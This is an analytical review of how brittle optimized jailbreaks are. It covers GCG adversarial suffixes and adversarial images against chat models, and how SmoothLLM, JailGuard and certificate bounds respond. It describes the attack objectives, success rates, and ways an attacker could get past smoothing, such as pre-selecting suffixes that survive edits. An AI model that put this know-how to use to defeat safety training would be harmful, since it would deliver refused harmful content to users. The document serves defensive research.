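# Whether optimized jailbreak inputs stop working after small changes to the input

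## What it means for a jailbreak input to be brittle

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama to refuse requests for harmful material, such as weapon instructions or malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. People make jailbreaks in two ways. Some write a role-play story or another framing in which the request looks acceptable. Others run a program that tries out characters or pixel values, scores each candidate with a number computed from the model, and keeps the best. The result often means nothing to a human reader. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) made this distinction early, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They contrasted "social-engineering" attacks, which trick a model into playing a harmful role, with their own optimized inputs, which they made no effort to keep meaningful.

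A jailbreak is brittle if it loses most of its success under changes that leave an ordinary input's meaning intact, such as a few typos, a rewording or a slight crop. A mutation is a change of this sort made by a defender or tester, not by the attacker. People often claim that jailbreaks found by search are brittle, unlike readable ones. Defences such as SmoothLLM and JailGuard rely on this claim. SmoothLLM mutates copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses, while JailGuard checks whether the responses to mutated copies disagree.

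### One request in four forms

Take the request "Explain how to do X", where X stands for something the model's developer has trained it to refuse. It can reach the model in several ways:

- Plain. The model reads "Explain how to do X" and refuses.
- With an adversarial suffix, which is a searched-for string, usually gibberish, at the end of the request: "Explain how to do X vel ;]) plum Two {oro". (This string is made up and does nothing.)
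- Beside an adversarial image. The sentence is still the plain one, but it comes with a photograph whose pixels the attacker has shifted slightly. These shifts are the adversarial image perturbation.
- As a semantic jailbreak, which works through its readable meaning. The request might be a line in a play about an expert on X, or legible lettering inside a picture (a typographic image) that accompanies an innocuous sentence.

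*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) similarly sorts attacks on image-reading models into "construction-based" attacks, such as typographic images, and "optimization-based" attacks, which adjust pixels.

For text, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines "semantic" more strictly. The prompt must be fluent language with ordinary perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model), and it must contain no short stretch of text whose removal would stop the attack from working. The second condition already favours the conclusion that such prompts survive a few random typos, because it rules out prompts that typos could disable by damaging one short stretch.

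The categories also overlap. Pratap and colleagues group the attacks AutoDAN and PAIR with gibberish suffixes because both are automated, but AutoDAN evolves its prompts partly by paraphrasing, and PAIR uses one language model to persuade another to comply. An input can therefore be found by search and still work because of its meaning. If such a prompt survives a mutation, the interpretation of that result depends heavily on which group the prompt was put in.

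### What the search optimizes, and why the result might fail nearby

The standard suffix search is GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It doesn't look for a harmful answer directly. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply with an affirmative phrase, "Sure, here is" plus a restatement of the request, because a model that has started that way tends to carry on. In symbols, the search minimizes

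L = −log p(affirmative opening | request + suffix).

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each round, GCG uses gradients to find promising single-token replacements, tests a batch of them, and keeps the one with the lowest loss L. GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from the open model Vicuna.

Pixels are easier to search than tokens because they vary almost continuously. The usual method, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, shifts every value slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and then pulls back any value that is too far from the original. The maximum allowed change is called the budget, ε. With colour values from 0 to 255, ε = 16/255 means that no value may change by more than 16. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language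 Models*, optimized images to make a model produce a small set of derogatory sentences, and found that the same images made it comply with many other harmful requests. Larger budgets generally made the attack more successful. For requests to attack people over their identity, the success rate on the open model MiniGPT-4 was 61.5% at 16/255 and 77.7% at 64/255.

Both basic searches compute the loss only on the exact string or image, not on slightly altered copies, so the solution may fail after almost any small change. Some direct evidence suggests that most tokens in a suffix matter. *Mask-GCG* (2025) put the share of high-impact tokens at about 83%. If a mutation changes two tokens at random, the chance that it hits at least one of these is about 97% (1 − 0.17²). Typing errors can also do more damage than they appear to, because one changed character can split a token into several different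 ones.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that early adversarial images, made to fool image classifiers, also typically lost some of their effect when rotated or shifted. Researchers measured this with the "destruction rate", the share of adversarial images that no longer fool the classifier after a transformation.

There are reasons to doubt or at least limit the narrow-peak story. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes against several requests and several models at once, and the resulting prompts also worked on models not used in the optimization. They succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. An input that still works on a different model is not fitted entirely to a single case. By contrast, *SALSA* (2026) notes that suffixes optimized for individual requests can overfit and transfer poorly. An input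 that tolerates one kind of change may still fail under another. In preliminary experiments, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that perturbations that worked across many images were not inherently robust to transformations.

The same work remedied this by averaging the loss over many transformed copies during the search. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that hardening images against random noise alone also made them much more robust to rotation, blur and JPEG compression. These experiments concern misclassified images, and jailbreaks may differ, but the results suggest that brittleness comes from the objective the attacker chose and that a different one could remove it.

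### What remains when the attack fails

GCG adds a suffix to the user's request and leaves the request itself intact. If a mutation disables the suffix, the model receives "Explain how to do X" and some noise, which is close to the input its developers trained it to refuse. Similarly, if a mutation spoils the pixel pattern in an adversarial image paired with a typed request, an ordinary photograph and a plain harmful request remain. A trivial edit can therefore turn an answer into a refusal by removing what was suppressing the refusal, even if the model is no more cautious than before.

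A changed jailbreak input's success rate should be compared with the model's compliance rate without the attack, which varies widely between models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) sent prompts without a suffix to the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and success was close to zero. Qi and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 a set of 40 harmful instructions, ten tries each, beside an unaltered image, and it complied in 20.0% to 50.1% of cases, depending on the category of harm. The upper figure is for violence and crime, where the adversarial image at ε = 16/255 raised compliance to 80.0%. If a mutation completely removed the perturbation's effect, success would fall from 80% to about 50%, so the attack would seem to have kept most of its strength even though the altered pixels no longer contributed anything.

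Qi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they purified their images by adding noise and having an image-generating model restore them. In a separate test with prompts that invite toxic text, an image optimized with no limit on ε made 66.0% of outputs toxic. Purification lowered that share to between 31.0% and 33.8%, compared with 34.8% for an unaltered image. The recovery was less complete at ε = 16/255, with 37.5% to 49.8% of outputs still toxic.

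Semantic jailbreaks have no such detachable part. A typo in a role-play prompt leaves the story and the request in place, so there is less reason to expect a refusal. With a typographic image, a crop that cuts through the lettering can remove the request, which leaves the model nothing to refuse, and it may reply about something else.

### Success, divergence and detection

Experiments on mutated jailbreaks report at least three different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

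The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful answer. ASR after mutation is the same share measured on altered inputs. The choice of judge can affect the measured ASR as much as the mutation does. Early studies, including *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". Tan and colleagues tested one attack on a small model and got an ASR of 93.3% with this rule and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. The rule would also overstate how well an attack survives mutation, because a confused reply to a garbled prompt contains none of the listed phrases and so counts as a success.

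Response divergence measures how much a model's responses to several mutated copies of one input differ in meaning. In the version that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use in *JAILGUARD*, each response becomes a vector, and the cosine between two vectors gives their similarity. For each response i, one rescales its similarities to all the responses so that they sum to one, which gives a distribution Qᵢ. The difference between two responses is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

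D(Qᵢ‖Qⱼ) = Σₓ Qᵢ(x) log(Qᵢ(x)/Qⱼ(x)).

This is zero when the two distributions match. If any pair exceeds a threshold (0.02 for text on GPT-3.5), the input counts as an attack. The third quantity is a detector's accuracy, the share of all inputs, both attacks and harmless ones, that it classifies correctly.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Each row represents one input and eight mutated copies of it, and all four attacks worked before mutation. Similarity is 1 between two replies of the same kind, 0.2 between a harmful answer and a refusal, and 0.6 between two different poems.

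| Input | Replies to the eight copies | ASR after mutation | Largest divergence | Verdict at threshold 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 8 refusals | 0% | 0 | harmless (wrong) |
| Suffix B | 4 answers, 4 refusals | 50% | 1.07 | attack (right) |
| Role-play A | 8 matching answers | 100% | 0 | harmless (wrong) |
| Role-play B | 7 answers, 1 refusal | 88% | 0.83 | attack (right) |
| Request for a poem | 8 different poems | no attack | 0.04 | attack (wrong) |

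Suffix A is as brittle as an attack can be, since all eight of its copies are refused, but its divergence is zero because eight refusals resemble one another as closely as eight answers do. Zhang and colleagues handle this case with a separate rule that flags any input whose copies are all refused. Mutation hardly affects Role-play B, yet a single refusal among its eight replies raises its divergence to about forty times the threshold. The detector classifies two of the five inputs correctly, or three with the extra rule, but we can't tell from either score which attacks survived. Majority voting would give another score, because Role-play B would succeed every time and Suffix B, with exactly half its copies answered, would fail.

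### The claim in two parts

The first part of the claim is that optimized inputs are brittle, meaning that an adversarial suffix or image perturbation loses most of the success it adds once somebody mutates the input. A suffix that still worked after a tenth of its characters had changed would count against this, as would an image that still worked after ordinary compression or a light crop. If the attacker had built those mutations into the search, the result would refute only the stronger view that optimized inputs are brittle by nature, and the claim could still be true of ordinary searches. A drop in success is also weak evidence of brittleness if the attack rarely worked to begin with. For example, Tan and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, measured a success rate of just 4.0% for GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, so a fall from there to zero would show very little.

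The second part is that semantic jailbreaks are not brittle. A role-play prompt that stopped working after a paraphrase or a few typos would be evidence against this, as would a typographic image that stopped working while people could still read it. A blur that makes the words unreadable wouldn't count, since it would destroy the meaning of an ordinary input too. Here too, the attack must work on the model before the change is tested. Pratap and colleagues gave 100 publicly circulating semantic jailbreaks to six open models. Four refused every one, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56.

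People often infer from the second part that the model's responses to altered copies of a semantic jailbreak stay the same. This claim needs its own evidence, as Role-play B shows, and the literature openly disagrees about it. Pratap and colleagues list survival under paraphrase and character edits among the marks of a semantic jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues assume that attacks of every kind are less robust than benign inputs, because they think hand-made templates are also elaborate constructions that a minor change can spoil. The two positions conflict if both are about ASR, but both could be right if the first is about ASR and the second is about divergence.

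## Random character edits to adversarial suffixes

The evidence that adversarial suffixes are brittle traces largely to one experiment on models that are now three years old. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran GCG against two open models, Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), and then made random character edits to the resulting suffixes. The requests came from AdvBench, the list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Some of its 520 entries are near-duplicates, including 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions in slightly different words.

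GCG ran for 500 rounds per request with 512 candidates in each round, or about 256,000 queries for a single suffix. The suffixes averaged about 100 characters. Left alone, they succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about 51% of requests to Llama 2. Robey and colleagues then changed 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters in one of three ways:

- Insert: add a random character after each of several randomly chosen characters.
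- Swap: replace randomly chosen characters with random ones.
- Patch: replace one unbroken run of characters with random ones.

The attack success rate fell by at least half at nearly every edit rate. The size of the drop at a 10% edit rate is less clear because Robey and colleagues give conflicting accounts. In the body of the paper, they write that insert and patch edits bring success below 1%, but in the caption of the figure showing these results, they write that swap edits do. In a DebugML blog post, they name insert and swap edits and claim only a tenfold drop. Other numbers in the paper resolve most of the conflict, but they come from the full defence, which does more than edit a suffix.

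### Edited copies and a majority vote

SmoothLLM wraps around an existing model and needs no retraining. For each incoming prompt it does the following:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, independently, change q% of the characters at random.
3. Send every copy to the model.
4. Label each reply as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the other replies at random.

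The defender edits the whole prompt because they don't know whether it contains a suffix or where one begins. The average attacked prompt for Vicuna had 179 characters, 106 of them in the suffix. A 10% swap edit therefore changes 17 characters, about ten in the suffix and seven in the request.

SmoothLLM's majority vote magnifies the effect of the edits. With ten edited copies, an attack must succeed on at least six, since a tie counts against it. If each copy succeeds with probability 0.6, the attack wins the vote 63% of the time. That falls to about 5% at a probability of 0.3 and 0.6% at 0.2. A success rate below 1% under SmoothLLM therefore doesn't mean that a single edit disables the suffix, because a suffix that still works in one edited copy out of five will almost never win a vote of ten.

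### How much one edit removes

The results for two copies are the most informative because the vote is then simple, with the attack succeeding only if both copies do. If p, the chance that one edited copy succeeds, differs from prompt to prompt, the two-copy success rate is the average of p². The success rate of one edited copy is the average of p. It must be at least the two-copy rate, because p² never exceeds p, and at most the square root of the two-copy rate. It would equal the lower limit if some suffixes survived every edit and the rest survived none, and the upper limit if all suffixes were equally fragile.

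The table gives the success rates that Robey and colleagues measured at q = 10%, with the implied range for one copy in the last column. (They put Llama 2's undefended rate at 52.0% here and 51% elsewhere.)

| Model | Edit | No defence | Two copies | One copy (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Insert | 98.0% | 19.1% | 19.1–43.7% |
| Vicuna | Swap | 98.0% | 13.9% | 13.9–37.3% |
| Vicuna | Patch | 98.0% | 39.8% | 39.8–63.1% |
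| Llama 2 | Insert | 52.0% | 2.8% | 2.8–16.7% |
| Llama 2 | Swap | 52.0% | 3.1% | 3.1–17.6% |
| Llama 2 | Patch | 52.0% | 11.0% | 11.0–33.2% |

None of these ranges goes below 1%, so a single 10% edit of the whole prompt can't have had the effect that either the text or the caption describes. An edit confined to the suffix would change about as many of the suffix's characters. Even the tenfold drop in the blog post is too large for Vicuna, where one swap edit cut success by at most a factor of seven.

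The likely explanation is in an appendix, where Robey and colleagues write that they made the figure by running SmoothLLM with two to ten copies. The plotted rates would then include the effect of the vote. With more than six copies, swap edits brought the rates for both models below 1%, which agrees with the caption. The mention of patch edits in the text looks like a mistake, since patches were the least effective edit on both models.

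In 2023, a 10% character edit removed much of a suffix's success, though far from all of it on Vicuna. By the definition used here, GCG suffixes were brittle under swap and insert edits. Patch edits on Vicuna are a borderline case because between 40% and 63% of attempts still worked.

In the experiment's best-known result, SmoothLLM brought GCG's success rate below 1% on seven models. Five of these were commercial models that GCG couldn't attack directly, so Robey and colleagues sent them suffixes optimized on Vicuna. Without the defence, these suffixes succeeded 28.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, 24.9% on PaLM 2, 5.6% on GPT-4, 1.6% on Claude 2 and 1.3% on Claude 1. A fall from 1.3% to below 1% is hardly evidence that the defence works. With suffixes optimized on Llama 2, the success rate on both Claude models was below 1% even without SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues also tried 30 combinations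 of N and q and plotted only the best one for each model, which makes the defence look slightly more effective than it is.

A more convincing test used fixed settings on JailbreakBench, a benchmark with a shared set of requests and a shared judge. The test used ten copies of each prompt, with 5% of the characters changed. GCG's success rate fell from 58% to 1% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-3.5. Deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary instead cut the rate to 10% on Vicuna and 4% on GPT-3.5, so most of these suffixes needed their nonsense words to work.

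An input counts as brittle only if it fails under edits that leave ordinary inputs working, but these edits also harmed performance on ordinary inputs. Llama 2 normally answered 76.7% of questions correctly on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense on which guessing would score 50%. With 5% of characters swapped and two copies, its score fell to 55.1%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 58.8%. Using 20 copies raised the scores to 64.3% and 66.1%, and patch edits did less harm than swaps.

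A person would still understand the text despite most of these typos, and a single word can matter more in a two-choice question than in a request for bomb-making instructions. But some of the apparent fragility of suffixes may come from the trouble 2023 models had with garbled text in general. The ideal control would apply the same edits to ordinary requests of the same length and count how many the model still understood.

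### Why a few characters matter

Part of the cause is probably tokenization, since a typing error can break one token into several. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) gives the example of "apple" scrambled to "apepl", which may become the tokens "ap", "e" and "pl". If an edit does this inside a suffix, it replaces a token that GCG selected with fragments that GCG never tested in that position.

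Robey and colleagues tried to run GCG on several edited copies of a suffix at once. The copies had different numbers of tokens, so their gradients had different sizes and the program couldn't add them. The search failed within a few rounds.

For a rough estimate, suppose that a token in a Vicuna suffix averages five characters, which would give the suffix about 21 tokens. If each character has a 10% chance of being swapped, a token has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of remaining unchanged. Swapping about ten characters would therefore alter eight or nine of the 21 tokens.

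A patch changes seventeen characters in a row, which cover only about four such tokens. Many patches also miss the suffix, because in a prompt of average length about 35% of the possible positions lie entirely within the request. These misses probably explain most of the gap between patch edits and the other two kinds of edit, but they don't explain all of the surviving attacks. If every patch that touched a suffix had disabled it, both copies would have succeeded only about 12% of the time (0.35²), but the measured rate was 39.8%.

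Tokenization can't be the whole cause, because typos also break up the tokens of ordinary words. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* includes an experiment that split each word of otherwise clean text at a random point, so that the model received the wrong fragments. Models did worse than on normal text but were still notably robust. This may be because a model can work out "apple" from its pieces, using the spelling and the rest of the sentence. A gibberish suffix contains no word to recover, so if its effect depends on particular tokens, the model can't restore them after an edit. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither experiment tests it directly.

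An attack can also survive some changes to its suffix. *Mask-GCG* classifies most suffix tokens as high-impact, so an edit that alters eight or nine tokens will almost certainly hit several of those. Yet at least 13.9% of swapped copies still worked on Vicuna. Either many high-impact tokens help the attack without being essential, or some of those successes weren't real.

### Confused replies that count as jailbreaks

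Robey and colleagues scored GCG attacks on AdvBench with the keyword judge from the original GCG study, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a jailbreak. With four or fewer copies of the prompt, changing 20% of the characters sometimes produced a higher attack success rate than changing fewer.

This happened because the prompts were often unreadable at 20%, and the model answered that the question was a string of unrelated words and symbols. In one example, Llama 2 received a garbled request for a website that helps people cheat in exams. It thanked the user for the "guidelines", promised to be ethical and said that the statement made no sense. The reply contained none of the listed phrases, so the judge recorded a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues call the edit rate at which this starts to happen the incoherency threshold, and they recommend a q low enough that the prompt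 keeps its meaning.

Some of the successes in the table above may be of this kind, though Robey and colleagues describe the problem at high edit rates and don't say how common it was at 10%.

SmoothLLM also uses the judge to choose which reply to return, so the judge's mistakes can do more harm than misreporting a result. If ten copies produce two harmful answers, five confused replies and three refusals, a correct judge would count two jailbreaks, and SmoothLLM would return one of the eight harmless replies. The keyword judge would count seven jailbreaks, and SmoothLLM would return one of those seven replies at random, giving the attacker a harmful answer 29% of the time. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) tests a new attack against SmoothLLM with six copies and 10% replacement. It corrects the scoring by using a separate evaluator for the returned reply, but refusal phrases still decide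 the vote.

Keyword lists can also count harmful answers as refusals, since the list for commercial models included "legally", "creativity" and "self-care". The success rates before the edits may be too high as well, because Tan and colleagues measured much higher rates with keywords than with GPT-4o as the judge. Vicuna's 98% may therefore include many replies that began "Sure, here is" and then gave nothing harmful. The keyword method was useless on GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning text rarely contained the usual refusal phrases. These errors make the size of the fall uncertain, but the drop from 58% to 1% on JailbreakBench shows that success rates did fall.

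### An attacker who expects the edits

An attacker who knew about SmoothLLM could look for suffixes that tolerate typos, and Robey and colleagues tried to do this themselves.

GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly because it needs a gradient, and random edits followed by a yes-or-no vote don't provide one. The natural alternative is to average the loss over many edited copies, as *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* did to make adversarial images robust. This failed because the copies had different numbers of tokens. Robey and colleagues then built a substitute target that randomly replaced whole tokens, which kept the token count fixed. They optimized suffixes against the substitute and tested them on SmoothLLM with ten copies, where these suffixes did no better than ordinary ones.

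This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the search prepared the suffixes for whole-token replacement, whereas SmoothLLM's character edits split tokens and change their number. As with images, tolerance of one kind of change doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The test shows that this preparation failed, but one better matched to character edits might have succeeded. In later work, other attacks have got past SmoothLLM, so the result doesn't hold generally.

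### Newer models

Robey and colleagues now make more modest claims for SmoothLLM. In the 2023 abstract, they described it as the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks and reported an attack success rate below one percentage point. In the journal abstract, they call it "an algorithm" that offers "improved robustness". The defense still rests on the finding that character-level changes break these prompts.

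In the closest thing to a retest, *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) edited GCG suffixes for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, the same model families as in the original test. The attack success rate fell steeply as they changed more characters, but it didn't reach zero. This contradicts the assumption behind SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee that a suffix always fails past a fixed number of changes. They assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the edits, and they caution that their results may not carry over to other models.

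No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a leading model from 2026. Plain GCG may succeed too rarely on such a model, as it did on GPT-OSS-20B, for a drop to be measurable. Tan and colleagues had more success with requests for harmful code, at 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B and 63.4% on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, so a retest with those requests would have some successes to measure. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) reports the closest test on newer models, using suffixes from a different kind of search. Shortening them barely changed the success rate on Qwen2.5-3B, which was about 90% either way and already high without a suffix.

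## How success falls as more characters change

An attack fails more often as more characters of its suffix change, and any guarantee for SmoothLLM depends on how quickly the failure rate rises. Robey and colleagues assumed a sharp cutoff. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack works when fewer than k characters are changed and fails when k or more are. For example, if k were 6, the attack would still work after any five characters were changed but would fail once a sixth was.

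They describe this as a simplifying assumption, which they used to study how many copies SmoothLLM needs and how many characters it should change. The assumption let them derive a formula for the defence success probability (DSP), the chance that SmoothLLM returns a harmless reply to an attacked prompt. Researchers call such a result a certificate because it proves that a defence works with a stated probability if certain assumptions hold.

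Taken literally, the definition is very unlikely to be true, because it covers every string of the same length, including any other suffix that works. If GCG ran twice on one request and found two working suffixes with few characters in common, neither would be k-unstable for any small k. But the formula depends only on the weaker claim that k or more random edits stop the attack.

### From one edited copy to the vote

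Take a prompt of 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the suffix. SmoothLLM swaps 10% of all the characters, or 24, in each copy. On average ten of these edits land in the suffix, but the number varies from copy to copy. For a prompt of m characters with a suffix of s characters and M edits, the chance that exactly i edits land in the suffix is

Pr(X = i) = C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

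where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The numerator counts the ways to pick i positions inside the suffix and the remaining M − i outside it. The denominator counts all the ways to pick M positions.

The formula printed by Robey and colleagues has C(M, i) where it should have C(s, i). With the misprint, the probabilities in this example would add up to about 0.006% instead of 100%, so they presumably used the correct version to calculate the high guarantees they plotted.

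If the suffix is k-unstable, a copy is harmless exactly when at least k suffix characters change. The chance that one copy is harmless, α, is therefore the sum of Pr(X = i) over every i from k upwards. (The full formula also allows for swaps that pick the original character again. This happens once in 100 swaps with the alphabet they used, and the figures below ignore it.)

SmoothLLM blocks the attack if at least half of the N copies are harmless. The edits to each copy are independent, so the vote works like N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α:

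DSP = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N. For the 240-character prompt, this gives:

| k | One copy harmless (α) | DSP, two copies | DSP, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.8% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 86.3% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 82.6% | 80.3% |
| 12 | 25.5% | 44.5% | 8.4% |

At k = 12, most copies still carry a working attack, so the vote favours the attacker and ten copies protect the model much less than two do. Two copies also do slightly better than ten at k = 10, because ties go to the defender and are most common in small votes. The guarantee is strong if k is well below the average number of edits that land in the suffix, and very weak if k is much above it. Robey and colleagues calculated guarantees for k = 2, 5 and 8 but did not measure k directly. Their experiment with edited suffixes gave average success rates, not a cutoff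 for each suffix.

The derivation also ignores damage to the request. The definition covers changes only to the suffix, but about 14 of the 24 edits in this example change the request. These edits could help the defender by obscuring what the user wants, or they could produce a confused reply that the judge counts as a jailbreak.

### A slope instead of a cutoff

If all suffixes shared one cutoff, the success rate would drop to zero there. In their test with 500 harmful requests, Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead saw it level off above zero, and they fitted it with a curve of the form

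ASR(k) ≈ a × e^(−bk) + c.

Here k is the number of characters changed, a is the part of the success rate that edits can remove, b sets how fast it disappears, and c is a floor that remains however many characters change. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the fits are:

- Swap edits: ASR(k) ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013
- Patch edits: ASR(k) ≈ 0.165e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

The paper's labels are inconsistent, since the main text takes the patch curve from a figure captioned as showing swap edits. The appendix makes it fairly clear which curve belongs to which edit type. It uses the 0.292 curve in the proof for swap edits and describes swaps as having the faster decay and the lower floor, which fits the assignment above.

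| Characters changed | Swap fit | Patch fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 24 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Each time about two more characters are swapped, the part of the success rate that these changes can remove falls by half. A patch has to be about six characters longer to have the same effect.

The fits are probably unreliable near zero edits. With no edits, both curves describe the same attack on the same model, so they should start at the same point, but the top row shows different values. Both values are also well below the 51% that Robey and colleagues measured for unedited suffixes on Llama 2. The fits look more plausible with more edits. SmoothLLM's two-copy results imply that one swap edit, which changed about nine characters in the suffix, left between 6% and 34% of the original successes on Llama 2. The fitted rate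 at ten swaps is within that range, at about 7% of its starting value.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the exponential shape by assuming that each edit has the same independent chance, p, of hitting a critical character in the suffix. The attack then survives k edits with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The swap fit corresponds to p ≈ 31%, far below the share of suffix tokens that *Mask-GCG* rated as high-impact. The patch fit gives only 11% for the same kind of suffix. Independence is a poor assumption for patches, because neighbouring characters often belong to the same token and damaging a token twice adds little.

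Kumarappan and Mehrotra treat the gradual decay as strong evidence against the k-unstable assumption. It rules out a single cutoff for all suffixes, but each suffix could still have its own. If k were 2 for some suffixes, 5 for others and 20 for a few, the average success rate would fall gradually even though each attack stopped abruptly. Telling these cases apart would require changing the same number of characters in many copies of one suffix and checking whether some copies work while others fail. The difference matters for SmoothLLM because its vote can only help against a suffix that sometimes fails.

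### Why the curve stops above zero

The critical-character argument explains why success falls as more characters change, but not why it levels off at a floor above zero, since (1 − p)ᵏ shrinks towards zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute the floor to attacks that still work after edits. They also write that it varies with how the jailbreak detector interacts with each model's outputs, which suggests that some of the attacks counted as successful are scoring errors.

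For swap edits, a floor of 1.3% is only six or seven prompts out of 500. A judge could produce the whole floor by mistaking that many confused replies for jailbreaks, as the keyword judge did in the SmoothLLM experiments. A few requests might also be mild enough for Llama 2 to answer without any suffix. Sending each request with random characters in place of the suffix would show how much of the floor comes from these two sources.

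The patch floor is higher, at about 21 prompts in 500. Another possible cause of this floor is that some of the surviving attacks may have had an intact suffix, since patches sometimes land outside the suffix, according to the appendix. But in the description of the experiment, the edits are applied to the suffix itself. If patches could miss the suffix, k in the patch fit would not be the number of suffix characters changed, and it would be wrong to treat it as that number when using the fit in a certificate.

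### A certificate that allows for survivors

To replace the cutoff, Kumarappan and Mehrotra define a suffix as (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changed suffix characters still produces a jailbreak with probability at most ε:

Pr(jailbreak | at least k suffix characters changed) ≤ ε.

This ε is a probability and has nothing to do with the pixel budget in image attacks. The definition concerns only the random edits that SmoothLLM makes, including those to the request, so another working suffix somewhere else no longer contradicts it. It makes no claim about copies with fewer than k changes. For the certificate, they assume the worst and count all of those copies as successful attacks, which gives

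α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(X ≥ k).

The vote formula stays the same. The paper illustrates it with an organisation that runs Llama 2 and wants to block GCG attacks at least 95% of the time. As above, the prompt has 240 characters and a 100-character suffix. SmoothLLM makes 24 swap edits per copy, and the organisation accepts ε = 0.05.

1. Find k. The swap fit drops to 0.05 at k = 5.49, so k = 6.
2. Find the chance that at least six of the 24 edits land in the suffix. It is 97.8%.
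3. Multiply by 1 − ε. One copy is harmless with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.
4. Find the smallest N for which the vote reaches 95%. One copy gives only 92.9%. With two copies, the attack must succeed on both, so the defence works with probability at least 1 − 0.071² = 99.5%.

Two copies are therefore enough. Three give 98.6%, which is lower than for two because an odd number of copies can't tie, and ten give 99.998%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra set out to find the minimum N but settle on N = 10 as "typically sufficient". Ten copies meet the target, though that is five times as many as needed. The plot they refer to uses k = 8 instead of 6, but this doesn't explain the difference. With k = 8, the bound on α falls to 82.0%, and two copies still give 96.8%.

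A more general inequality comes closer to ten. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, showed that a vote fails with probability at most δ if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For α = 0.929 and δ = 0.05, this requires nine copies. The paper calls the bound tight, but it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers averages of independent outcomes in general and overestimates how many copies are needed when α is this high.

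Lin and colleagues drop k and treat α as a function of q, the share of characters changed. To calculate the necessary q, they still make an assumption about how fragile attacks are, namely that α rises by at least a constant amount for each percentage point added to q. That assumption can hold only over a limited range, since α can't exceed 1 and the measured curves flatten.

### Where the guarantee stops

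The main weakness of the worked example is that it takes ε from an average over many prompts, whereas the vote formula needs ε to hold for each suffix. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive every edit and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average survival rate after six changes is 5%, as the organisation required, but the vote would never block the robust suffixes. SmoothLLM would therefore block about 95% of attacks whether it used two copies or ten, well below the promised 99.998%.

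An attacker could also generate a batch of suffixes, test each one on randomly edited prompts, and send only those that still work. The certificate doesn't cover this because it assumes a non-adaptive attacker and because the fitted curves describe suffixes that weren't selected for robustness.

The average probably also includes prompts that never worked. The swap fit starts at 30.5%, so a 4.4% success rate after six changes means about 14% of the originally successful attacks survived. With ε = 0.14, the bound on α is about 84%. Two copies would still block 97% of attacks, but three would block only 93%, and ten would block 99.8%. Ten copies therefore look more sensible, although the calculation relies on the doubtful left end of the curve.

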